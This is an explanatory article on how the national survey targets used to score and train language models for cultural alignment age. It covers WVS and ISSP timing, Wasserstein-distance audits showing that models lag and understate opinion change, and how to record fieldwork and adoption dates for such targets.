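# Dating and updating the survey targets used for cultural alignment of AI

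## What a cultural alignment target is and why it ages

A cultural alignment target is a record of a population's values or opinions, usually a national survey, that developers train a language model towards or researchers score it against. The target ages because interviewers collect the answers once, while opinion in the country keeps changing. A target is static if it comes from a single survey round and has neither a date nor a plan for revision.

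A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When given a questionnaire, it produces opinions that come from two stages of training, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu explain in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model a statistical starting point that reflects human opinions. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give the answers that human raters prefer, which shifts the model towards the raters' views. Alignment means making a model behave as people want, and cultural alignment also concerns which people those are. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) define cultural alignment as a system's ability to adjust to a cultural context and respond in a way that reflects that culture's values, opinions and knowledge.

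Researchers usually test cultural alignment with a survey. Bravansky and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. They asked it 72 two-option questions a hundred times per country and compared the spread of its answers with that of human respondents. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), Saha, Khurana and colleagues instead had six models estimate what share of a country's people would pick each answer. The human answers used for comparison tend to come from the same source. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four recent models with 13 countries on 101 questions, all from a survey round dated 2017–2022, the newest available to its authors.

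### Describing a population and behaving towards it

A target can serve two purposes, and a stale one does different damage in each.

One purpose of a survey target is to check how well a model describes a country's people. Social scientists have proposed using language models as "silicon samples", cheap stand-ins for human respondents, and ordinary users ask models what people in some country think. The survey supplies the correct answers for both uses. The other purpose is to shape how the model behaves towards people in that country, including what it recommends, what it treats as offensive, and which view it presents as normal. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) uses survey answers as training data for this second purpose, and cites earlier work in which such training improved a model's detection of hate speech and offensive language.

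In survey answers reproduced by Saha and colleagues, 46.5% of French respondents in 2010 agreed or strongly agreed that people worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. In 2020, 17.4% did. A model that describes France from the 2010 figures misreports French opinion, and the error carries over into any study or campaign that relies on it. If developers had instead fitted the model's behaviour to those figures, it might treat environmental worry as overdone when a French user asks for help with a school essay or a household budget. Anyone with a newer survey can catch the false description, but the slanted help is harder to notice because the people who receive it asked about something else and never see a percentage.

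Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, point to a further harm on the descriptive side. A model that gives roughly the same values for a society in 1999 and in 2023 encourages essentialism, the belief that a group has a fixed inner nature that explains what its members are like.

Describing people's values accurately does not settle how a model should behave. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) built *WorldValuesBench*, a large test of whether models can predict people's survey answers from their country, education and other characteristics. They warned that a deployed model should avoid stereotypes and should not always tie its output to such characteristics. For example, a model can predict what most people in a country think about divorce without treating that as the user's own view.

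### The surveys and what they record

Three survey programmes matter most here. The World Values Survey (WVS) has questioned people in over 120 countries in successive rounds since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. The European Values Study (EVS), a sister programme, has shared many of its questions since the early 1980s. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, published by the German social science archive GESIS, combines the two for 92 countries and territories. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) began in 1984, according to ISSP's *The International Social Survey Programme*. It runs a survey every year on one topic, such as religion or the role of government, and returns to most topics about once a decade.

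These are repeated cross-sectional surveys: each round, or survey wave, puts the same questions to a new sample of people. They can show that a country's answers have changed, but not whose views changed. National figures can shift even if no one changes their mind, because older people die, younger ones enter the sample, and migrants arrive. A wave may stretch over several years, so the fieldwork year, when interviewers worked in a given country, is often more informative than the wave's label.

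Raw survey answers need adjustment before they become a target. A sample may have too few young men or too many graduates, and survey weights correct for this by counting some respondents more heavily. Saha and colleagues illustrate weighting with three people. Two agree with a statement and have a weight of 1 each, while the third disagrees and has a weight of 2. Each side has half the total weight, so the population estimate is an even split, although two of the three respondents agreed. The weighted shares across all the options form the response distribution.

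That calculation leaves out everyone who answered "don't know", and some questions have no usable answers at all. Daryani and colleagues found that the missing WVS items were concentrated among politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, so the data are thinnest where a developer may have few other sources. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They reviewed 20 cultural tests for language models and criticised the habit of treating countries as cultures, which hides disagreement within each country. They grant that surveys are attractive for large-scale comparison. Using a newer survey wave would not answer their objection, because the target would still be a national average.

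### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Researchers often reduce hundreds of survey questions to two dimensions. The Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places each country on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much weight people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The second runs from survival values, a concern with economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and political participation. Daryani and colleagues computed each country's position on both axes from ten indicators, including national pride and the qualities people want children to learn. They put the indicators on a common scale and averaged them. On that scale, most countries lie within about 0.70 units of zero on each axis, and the average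 country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes countries' relative positions as "astoundingly stable", while whole populations drift towards secular and self-expressive values as they grow richer and better educated. If so, a target that only ranks countries should age more slowly than one that records how many people hold a view. But the drift is not uniform. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues followed over roughly two decades, only four changed little, and six, including India, Japan and Indonesia, clearly reversed direction.

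The same announcement also calls the general drift on the map an "emancipatory moral progression". A developer who uses the map's axes to decide where a model should stand may unknowingly adopt the idea that movement in one direction is progress.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

To measure how far a target has aged, we need to quantify the difference between two response distributions. Most of this literature uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the fewest steps along the answer scale that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can be applied, for example, to a WVS question reproduced by Saha and colleagues, which asked respondents in Bangladesh whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country.

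| Answer | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) | Running total 1996 | Running total 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each gap between the running totals is the share of people who must cross the boundary below that answer. Out of every 100 people, 12.1 cross between "very good" and "fairly good", 32.2 cross the middle of the scale, and 31.3 cross between "fairly bad" and "very bad". The gaps add up to 75.6 steps per 100 people, or 0.756 of a step each. The longest possible move on a four-point scale is three steps, so dividing by three gives a normalised distance of 0.252, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means that everyone has moved from one end to the other. In general, for a scale of K equally spaced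 answers, with F standing for the running total as a proportion:

W(p, q) = ( |F_p(1) − F_q(1)| + … + |F_p(K−1) − F_q(K−1)| ) ÷ (K − 1)

Saha and colleagues class a change of up to 0.03 as stable and one of 0.20 or more as a very strong shift. They compared 10,360 pairs of answers across 72 countries, each pair being the oldest and newest available answers to the same question in the same country. About a quarter of the pairs were stable, and about a fifth had moved by 0.10 or more. These results show that targets age unevenly, but many of the pairs span decades, so they are much weaker evidence of what happens in five years.

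"Very bad" was the most common answer in Bangladesh in both years, so a target that stored only the most common answer would look up to date despite the shift. Among the pairs that had shifted, 68.2% kept the same top answer. Some standard measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ignore the order of the options. Zhao and colleagues imagine a question that everyone answers with 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the same score to a model that always predicts 2 and a model that always predicts 10, although the first is closer. The Wasserstein distance rates the first model as closer, but it assumes that all steps between options are equal, so moving from "fairly bad" to "fairly good" counts the same as moving from "fairly good" to "very good". It also gives the size of a change without its direction.

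Liu and colleagues turn the distance into an alignment score by subtracting it from 1 and averaging over questions. Against WVS answers from 2017–2022, GPT-5 averaged 0.86 across countries. On the army question, a model that exactly reproduced the 1996 answers would score 0.748 against the 2018 target, the same score that a model with the exact 2018 answers would get against the 1996 target. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the target is out of date.

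Daryani and colleagues use the term snapshot alignment for how closely a model's description of a society matches that society's latest survey result. They use change alignment for how well the model reproduces the direction, size and timing of measured change. A single survey wave can be used to test only snapshot alignment.

### From the interview to the model's retirement

Survey targets start to age before anyone trains or tests a model on them. According to GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme* page, ISSP delegates choose a topic three years ahead and settle the questionnaire about a year before fieldwork. Member countries deposit their data by 1 September of the year after the interviews. GESIS releases a first file about six months later, usually with 20 to 25 countries. It accepts late data until the following April and publishes the full file four or five months after that.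 On this schedule, an answer from January 2024 appears in the full file in late summer 2026, more than two and a half years after it was given.

The WVS is less regular, partly because the investigators in each country have to raise the money for their own fieldwork. Interviewers finished in the United States in May 2017, but the wave did not close until April 2024. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page records a last update that month, which added India and Uzbekistan. Earlier versions of the file were already in use by then. The next wave began in January 2024, and the World Values Survey gives its national investigators access to the results before the public. Saha and colleagues were still waiting for the release in October 2026.

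Someone then has to turn the file into a dataset for models. Zhao and colleagues took the 2017–2022 wave, kept 239 value questions, reworded them as prompts and published the result in 2024. Such a dataset doesn't include later survey waves unless somebody rebuilds it, and other researchers can go on using the old version for years.

The remaining delays come from the model and are short by comparison. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the model's training data end in June 2026, and the company released it that September and will keep it in service until at least September 2027. The earliest retirement date is therefore about 15 months after the last training text, whereas nine years have passed since the last WVS interviews in the United States. Retraining models more often would do little to fix an outdated survey target.

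Many years can pass between a survey and the retirement of a model scored against it. In 2026, Daryani and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.8 against each country's latest World Values Survey result, which for the United States dates from spring 2017. Anthropic will keep that model available until at least 28 May 2027, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and by then the American answers will be ten years old. The model's answers may also reflect older values. On average, the four models in the study resembled survey results 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest.

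Researchers and developers have three main remedies. They can date the target, update it when a new survey wave appears, or estimate present opinion from older surveys and whatever recent data exist (a nowcast). Revising the target also creates problems. A model whose target keeps changing may behave differently from one version to the next. If the target responds to recent data, interested parties have a reason to manipulate those data. Somebody also has to make a political choice about which changes to follow. The Bangladeshi figures show growing approval of army rule, but they don't settle whether an assistant in Bangladesh should speak of it more warmly.

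## Measuring how out of date a model's picture of a country is

An auditor measures how out of date a model's picture of a country is by comparing the model's answers with every past survey wave and finding the closest match. Two research groups did this on a large scale in 2026. In September, Daryani and colleagues compared models' answers with countries' past positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. In October, Saha and colleagues made a similar comparison for individual survey questions. Both found that models describe countries fairly well at one point in time but capture only part of how those countries have changed.

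### The audit step by step

An auditor needs questions that interviewers have asked in the same country, with the same answer options, in at least two waves. Testing whether a model follows a change of direction takes at least three. The audit then has five steps:

1. Ask the model how "a population of adults" would answer, without naming a country. This gives its default answer.
2. Ask about adults in a named country, without giving a year.
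3. Ask about adults in that country in each fieldwork year.
4. Compare the undated answer for the country with the result of every wave. The lag is the number of years between the closest wave and the latest one.
5. Compare the dated answers with each other. The differences between them are the changes that the model predicts, and the auditor checks their direction, size and timing against the survey.

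Daryani and colleagues carried out all five steps. Saha and colleagues always named the country, and they tested direction and size but not timing.

At each step the auditor asks the model for a response distribution instead of a single answer. Both groups relied on earlier research by Nicole Meister, Carlos Guestrin and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found that models reproduce human distributions more accurately when they state the percentages than when researchers ask for one answer many times and count the results.

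This table illustrates the calculation for the question about army rule in Bangladesh, using real survey figures and invented figures for the model.

| Answer | Survey 1996 (%) | Survey 2018 (%) | Model, no year (%) | Model, "in 1996" (%) | Model, "in 2018" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
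| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 60 | 63 | 55 |

The model's undated answer has a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.068 from the 1996 result and 0.184 from the 2018 result. If these were the only two waves, 1996 would be the closer match and the lag would be 22 years.

The model's answers for 1996 and 2018 differ by 0.063, whereas the survey results differ by 0.252. The model therefore predicts a quarter of the recorded change. To check the direction, the auditor subtracts the older running totals from the newer ones. This gives g = (12.1, 32.2, 31.3) for the survey and p = (3, 8, 8) for the model. The auditor then computes their cosine similarity:

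cos(g, p) = (g · p) ÷ (|g| |p|)

The result is 1 when the two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is almost exactly 1. The model's answers move in the right direction but not nearly far enough, and even its answer for 2018 is closer to the 1996 result (0.108) than to the 2018 result (0.144).

The method is the same on the Inglehart–Welzel map, except that the auditor measures the straight-line distance between two points and the angle between two movements.

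### How far models lag behind the latest survey

Daryani and colleagues covered 40 countries and tested four models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used WVS waves 4 to 7, with fieldwork from about 1999 to 2023, and asked each question ten times to average out random variation.

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position on the map. Naming the country reduced the average distance to between 0.153 and 0.238, which is small given that the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. For all four models, Argentina and Uruguay were among the five countries closest to the answers given when no country was named, so those answers were not culturally neutral.

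Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Most of these countries' languages have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The main results of Daryani and colleagues were as follows. The rows on change come from the dated prompts.

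| Measure | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from latest position | 0.153 | 0.238 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| Latest wave is the closest match | 56% | 58% | 42% | 36% |
| Average lag in years | 4.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Average lag in waves | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Share of change captured on clear paths | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Timing score (0 = no information) | 0.123 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.085 |
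| Reversals reproduced, out of 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The more accurate models were not always more up to date. Qwen placed countries least accurately but had one of the shortest lags, while Claude was the second most accurate and had the longest lag.

The lags cover the 36 countries that had moved noticeably. A lag can't be negative, because no wave is later than the latest. Suppose a model's picture of every country is current apart from random error. The error will sometimes push an answer closer to an older wave, and no negative lags can offset this, so the average lag will be above zero. All four lags are statistically distinguishable from zero, but this is therefore weak evidence that the models are out of date.

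Random choice is a more useful comparison. Of the 36 countries, 14 had four waves and 22 had three. Picking a wave at random for each country would give the latest one about 30% of the time and an average lag of about 1.2 waves. All four models did better than that, but Claude did only slightly better. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.25 waves, so its result is compatible with random choice. The results for Gemini and Qwen were clearly skewed towards recent waves.

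Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual questions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models on 408 questions in 72 countries, which gave the 10,360 pairs of older and newer results. To avoid confusing missing information about a country with missing information about its history, they kept only the three-quarters of country–question combinations where a model's undated answer came closest to the result for at least one year. The newest year was the best match in 46–48% of these cases and the oldest in about 37%.

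For Llama, they also calculated how often the newest survey year would be the best match by chance. On questions with two survey years, the newest was the best match 54.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. On questions with three or more, the figures were 36.3% and 30.9%. So Llama's default picture leaned only slightly towards the present.

### Why models can look current on average

An earlier study by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They compared models with WVS waves 5, 6 and 7 on 75 shared questions and concluded that models align best with contemporary opinion.

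This is partly because they averaged over countries, which can hide lags in individual ones. In Daryani and colleagues' results, Claude's answers were on average 0.180 units from the latest wave, 0.184 from the one before it and 0.227 from the one before that, so Claude looks current on this measure. But the latest wave was the closest match in only 13 of the 36 countries. An average can favour the latest wave if a model's answers are much closer to it in some countries, even when they are slightly closer to an older wave in most.

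Liu and colleagues also included only countries that a model already represented about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did. This left five to eight countries per model, most of them rich, such as Australia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The countries were selected by their fit to wave 7, which gave that wave an advantage. The finding is good evidence that models are not generally stuck in the 2000s, but it doesn't show whether a model's picture of Egypt or Indonesia is current.

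### Direction, size and timing of change

A model could have an accurate picture of a country today and no idea how it got there. The dated prompts test for this.

In the map study, the models usually got the broad direction right. Between the first and last surveys, they moved 83–92% of the 36 countries in a direction within 90 degrees of the true one, and 50–69% within 45 degrees. This is an easy test because most countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values. A model that moved every country that way would score well without any information specific to each country.

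The models were worse at judging the size of the change. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, they predicted only 45% to 68% of the real movement. In the four most stable countries, they predicted too much movement: 0.113 to 0.170 units, when the typical shift was 0.097. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, though.

The question-level results show the same two errors on a larger scale. When opinion had shifted very strongly, by 0.20 or more, the models gave identical distributions for both years in 10–33% of cases. When they predicted a change, it was typically 26–40% as large as the real one. When opinion had hardly moved, they still predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of cases. A predicted change is therefore a poor guide to how much opinion moved.

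The direction of large shifts was easier to predict. The median cosine similarity was 0.84 to 0.92 for very strong shifts, but only 0.21 to 0.50 for moderate ones.

Saha and colleagues also checked whether each dated answer was closer to the survey result for its own year. Among pairs where opinion had shifted, both answers were closer to the same year's result in 80–87% of cases, and each was closer to its own year's result in only 9–15%. The shared year was the older one about as often as the newer one, so the models' pictures were more often fixed than consistently old. A fixed picture may be accurate when the model is released, but it will become less accurate as opinion shifts.

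#### The shuffling test

Most countries drifted the same way, so Daryani and colleagues needed to separate a model's information about a particular country from its information about the general trend. They tested whether models could correctly date each change.

They divided each path into steps between consecutive waves and measured how well the direction of each predicted step matched the real one. They then shuffled the model's steps, so that its prediction for 2005–2012 might be compared with the country's real movement in 2012–2017. Shuffling keeps the general direction but removes the information about timing, so the score should fall if the model's predictions capture when a country changed.

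Gemini's average cosine similarity was 0.404 in the correct order and 0.281 after shuffling, which gives the timing score of 0.123 in the table. Claude's score was only just distinguishable from zero, and GPT-5.5's and Qwen's were not. The test has little power for the 22 countries with three waves, because three waves give only two steps, and shuffling can only swap them. In the 14 countries with four waves, GPT-5.5 also captured some of the timing. But when the researchers left out nine countries with incomplete survey data, only Gemini's score remained clearly above zero.

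Qwen captured more of the change on clear paths than any other model, but its answers did not reflect when the changes happened. An auditor who looked only at the size of the change would have ranked it first and missed this.

#### Reversals

Countries that changed course are a harder test, because extending the general trend gives the wrong answer. Six countries in the sample had clearly reversed: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each country gives 24 cases.

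In seven of them, the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave. Daryani and colleagues also required the model's path to cover at least half the distance that the country's did on the two steps around the turn. Four cases met both requirements: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right wave but covered only 19% of the real distance.

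The exact count depends on the threshold for success. Claude's path for India turned by 162 degrees and covered 48% of the distance, so a slightly looser rule would raise the count to five. Under either rule, the models missed most reversals. They tend to continue in the old direction, which matters for anyone who uses a model to judge whether a trend has continued since the last survey.

### Naming a year in the prompt

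In both studies, adding a year to the prompt did little to correct a model's out-of-date default picture.

Daryani and colleagues found that naming the latest fieldwork year changed the distance from the true position by less than 0.01 units for every model. This is a weak test on its own, since a question without a year already implies the present. Saha and colleagues also tried older years. Depending on the model, naming a year improved 20–44% of answers and worsened a similar share, so the average effect ranged from zero to a loss of 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale.

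There was one exception. When opinion had shifted very strongly, by at least 0.20, naming the older year brought the answers of all six models 0.03 to 0.05 closer to that year's result, a small gain compared with the shift. Naming the newer year had almost no effect even then.

Giving the model a year often made its answers less accurate. Saha and colleagues counted how often a model came within 0.10 of the survey result for both years. On stable questions, the dated answers did so in 54–80% of cases, while reusing the undated answer for both years did so in 64–88%. On questions with very strong shifts, the dated answers succeeded in 10–20% of cases and the undated answer in none, because a single distribution can't be within 0.10 of two results more than 0.20 apart. The models' response to a year therefore contains some real information about large changes, along with a good deal of noise.

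### Topics and regions

The models tracked political and economic change least accurately. For WVS questions about democracy and political engagement, they were accurate for both years in 71% of stable cases but only 17% of cases with strong or very strong shifts. For ISSP questions about the family, they were accurate for both years in 40% of cases with such shifts, although opinion had moved further on the family than on any other ISSP topic.

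The gap between topics was even wider for the direction of change. Where opinion had shifted strongly, the models got the direction right on 94% of family questions, but on only 45–52% of questions about democracy, social inequality and work, which is about chance. One plausible reason is that family values have mostly followed the long-term drift towards self-expression, which a model can extrapolate, while views on democracy depend more on national events.

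Accuracy also differed by region, but only where opinion had changed. For stable WVS questions, it was 71–73% in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. After strong shifts, it fell to 35% in Western countries, 19% in sub-Saharan Africa, and 16% in both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. The regional gap was much smaller in the ISSP data, where accuracy was 30% for Western countries and 23–29% elsewhere.

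A developer who tests a model on a single survey wave could miss this problem. The model might seem equally good at describing Western and Middle Eastern countries, then become outdated faster for the Middle East when opinion changes.

### How far to trust survey-style questions

All these results assume that a model's answers to survey questions reflect a reasonably stable picture of a country, but several studies give reasons to doubt this.

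Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the option's number instead of its text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above others when it had to choose between them. When the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that every time.

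The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map have the same weakness. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models to answer them as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. Answering as the German man, GPT-4o rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. When the researchers reversed the scale, its answer was equivalent to 3 on the original scale. DeepSeek-R1's alignment score for Germany fell from 89% with the standard options to 75% with reversed options and 62% when it had to take a stance in its own words. Kabir and colleagues argue that open-ended questions reveal better alignment, but with ten questions and three countries, their results are stronger evidence that the format matters than that any one format is best.

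These studies mostly asked a model for a single answer, either for itself or in the role of a person. The audits asked it to estimate how a population would respond, which seems to work better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several ways of including a country in the prompt. Asking for a third-person forecast of people's answers brought three of the four models' answers closest to the real responses, while role-play and telling the model about the user's country had weaker or less stable effects.

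Forecasts still depend on how the prompt is worded. Saha and colleagues tried two alternative instructions with Llama on 300 pairs, asking it to imagine a nationally representative survey or a group of 100 adults. These changed the predictions by an average of 0.069 and 0.060, while repeating the same prompt changed them by 0.003. Real opinion moved by between 0.03 and 0.10 in more than half of the pairs in the full dataset, so a seemingly minor rewording can shift a forecast as much as real opinion shifts over a decade or more.

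When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options or changed the examples in the prompt, countries' alignment scores still correlated with the original scores at 0.966 or higher. This means only that well-matched countries remained well matched. If the new wording moved every answer in the same direction, the closest wave could change while the correlation stayed high.

This problem should affect the audit's measure of lag more than its measure of predicted change. The lag depends on the level of a model's answer, which changing the wording can easily shift. The predicted change is the difference between two answers to the same wording, so some of the effect should cancel out. Consistent with this, all three instructions that Saha and colleagues tried gave the same broad pattern, in which accuracy fell as real change grew and the models underestimated large changes.

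Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may fail even if it contains information about a country's past, because simply mentioning the year may not bring that information out. Both groups told the models to return only numbers, and neither let them search for survey results. A model that could write out relevant facts about Zimbabwe's recent history before answering, or look up the WVS tables, might do better. The audits measure what users get from a quick question, which may not be the best the model could provide. They also go out of date quickly, and neither includes the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

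### What an auditor can conclude

Khan and colleagues do not consider survey-based tests fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers fix their methods in advance, as social scientists do when they pre-register an experiment, and look for changes that would overturn the result. Someone auditing the age of a model's picture of a country should therefore choose the questions, prompts and distance measure beforehand and repeat the audit with several wordings. They should also report the result expected from picking a survey wave at random, and how well the undated answer does when reused for every year.

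The evidence for a lag is strongest when a country's opinions differ widely between survey waves and the model's answers are closest to the same wave under every prompt wording. If two waves differ by only 0.05 on a question, and rewording the prompt moves the answer by 0.06, the auditor can't tell which wave the model resembles. An average over many countries is more reliable, but it doesn't justify a claim about a single country, such as "this model is seven years behind on India".

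Conclusions about change are firmer, because two studies with different models, measures and survey questions both found that models understate large changes. A researcher who wants to know what people in a country thought in 2005 should therefore use a survey from that period rather than a model's reconstruction. Developers also have little reason to expect that adding the current year to a prompt will update a model's old picture of a country.

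A lag of zero means only that the model matches the latest survey, which for the United States measured opinion in 2017. A model could also be ahead of the survey if it picked up later changes from newer text, and the audit would count the difference as an error. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen all placed countries closer to the self-expression end of the map than the latest surveys did. Many countries were already moving that way, so some of the gap could be real change since the interviews. Real change is unlikely to explain all of it, because Claude and GPT-5.5 also placed countries too close to the traditional end, against the general drift. Only newer survey data can show how much of the gap is error.

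## Putting dates on the target

To date a cultural alignment target, a developer records with every response distribution when interviewers collected the answers and when the developer began using them. These dates let everyone who uses the target see how old it is. The developer also needs to note enough detail for someone else to find the same figures, and to set a date for checking whether they are still good enough to use.

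### Why a wave label is not enough

The World Values Survey labels its seventh wave "2017–2022", but the interviews span about six and a half years and end in 2023. GESIS lists the fieldwork dates for every country. The ages below are counted from the last day of fieldwork to 5 December 2026.

| Country | Fieldwork for WVS wave 7 | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 18 January – 7 March 2017 | 9.7 |
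| United States | 28 April – 31 May 2017 | 9.5 |
| Argentina | 4 – 19 July 2017 | 9.4 |
| Germany | 25 October 2017 – 31 March 2018 | 8.7 |
| Bangladesh | 3 – 24 December 2018 | 7.9 |
| Ukraine | 25 July – 14 August 2020 | 6.3 |
| Great Britain | 2 March – 7 September 2022 | 4.2 |
| India | 5 June – 2 July 2023 | 3.4 |

If a developer dated all of wave 7 to 2022, the Argentine answers would look five years newer than they are. A test that compares Argentina with India on "wave 7 values" compares opinions recorded six years apart.

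Even a year can be too coarse a date for a survey. Daryani and colleagues list Germany's survey under 2018, the most common interview year, although interviews began in October 2017. A few months rarely matter for values that change slowly, but they can matter a great deal around a major event. Ukraine's interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but the label "2017–2022" doesn't show this. In Mongolia, interviews ran from September 2019 to February 2021, so some people answered before the COVID-19 pandemic and others during it.

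The country and the label also do not always identify a single survey. Ten countries appear twice in the joint EVS/WVS file. Great Britain has one survey from 2018 and another from 2022, so a target marked "Great Britain, EVS/WVS 2017–2022" could come from either. The label has changed too. The World Values Survey called version 2.0.0 of the wave 7 file "2017–2020" before extending the range.

### When people held an opinion and when it entered the target

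Anyone who wants to repeat an old evaluation needs to know both when people held an opinion (the fieldwork date) and when a developer put that opinion into the target (the adoption date). These dates can be years apart.

Suppose a developer had tested a model's picture of India in January 2024 against the latest public WVS answers. Those answers would have come from the 2012 survey, because interviewers finished the next Indian survey in July 2023 but the WVS did not add the results to its file until April 2024.

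Suppose an auditor repeats the test in December 2026. If the auditor knows only the test date and picks the last interviews before it, they will use the 2023 answers, which the developer could not have had, and the model's score may change even though the model has not. If the auditor knows only when the developer adopted the target, they can look for the right file but can't tell that its Indian answers were already more than a decade old.

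The auditor also needs the version number. The European Values Study dates version 4.0.0 of the joint file to 14 December 2022 and version 5.0.0 to 24 June 2024. Both have "2017–2022" in the title, but only version 5.0.0 includes the later Indian interviews.

This kind of confusion can affect careful work. Daryani and colleagues cite version 3.0.0 of the all-waves WVS file, dated 2022, but their analysis includes Indian interviews from June and July 2023. That file can't contain those interviews, so the citation does not identify all the data they used.

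### An example record

Greece is a useful example because its wave 8 results are already public. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis ran the survey with the National Centre for Social Research (EKKE). diaNEOsis (2026) describes how they carried it out, and diaNEOsis' *WVS 2025* (2025) contains the answers used here. The adoption and review dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Country and survey | Greece, WVS wave 8, diaNEOsis and EKKE |
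| Question | Political placement, 1 = left, 10 = right (translated from the Greek results; full questionnaire attached) |
| Response distribution | 1–4: 27.8%; 5–6: 35.8%; 7–10: 27.9%; no answer: 8.5% |
| Fieldwork | 17 March – 2 April 2025 |
| Sample size | 1,200 |
| Interview mode | Face to face at home, and online panel |
| Release version | diaNEOsis results file, July 2025 |
| Weights | Published percentages used unchanged; name the weighting variable once individual answers are public |
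| Adopted | 1 December 2026 |
| Review by | 2 April 2028, or when the WVS releases wave 8, if earlier |

The target is already 20 months old when the developer adopts it. The release version also matters, because diaNEOsis later published a results file marked 31 March 2026, and "Greece 2025" could refer to either file.

The response distribution needs a note on missing answers, because leaving out the 8.5% who gave no answer raises the share in the middle group from 35.8% to 39.1%. The July 2025 figures also combine the ten points into three groups of unequal width, so the developer can't use them to calculate a Wasserstein distance on the full scale.

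With 1,200 respondents, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, assuming a simple random sample. Weighting usually widens the margin. How respondents were chosen also matters. Early waves of the European Values Study allowed quota samples, in which interviewers look for set numbers of people of each type, but waves since 2008 have used only probability samples, according to the study's *Surveys EVS* page.

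The record should include the interview mode because people may answer a sensitive question differently on a screen than in front of an interviewer. The 2017 Greek survey used face-to-face interviews with paper questionnaires, and the 2025 survey added an online panel. diaNEOsis reports that interest in politics has risen since the previous wave, but the change in method could account for some of that rise.

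A change in wording can also look like a change in values. Daryani and colleagues note that "quite happy" in wave 4 became "rather happy" in later waves. Another WVS question asks people to choose up to five important qualities for children to learn. Waves 4 and 5 offered ten qualities, and wave 7 added an eleventh, "good manners", at the top of the list. Some people who chose good manners may have dropped obedience or independence to make room for it, without caring any less about either.

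The name of the weighting variable matters because one dataset can contain several, which may give different percentages. Daryani and colleagues weighted their WVS data with S017, whereas GESIS uses gwght in its published tables for the joint file.

### The survey calendar in December 2026

For most countries, wave 7 is still the latest public data from the World Values Survey (WVS). The survey's *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)* page listed no newer wave for download in July 2026, and there was no sign of a public wave 8 file by early December.

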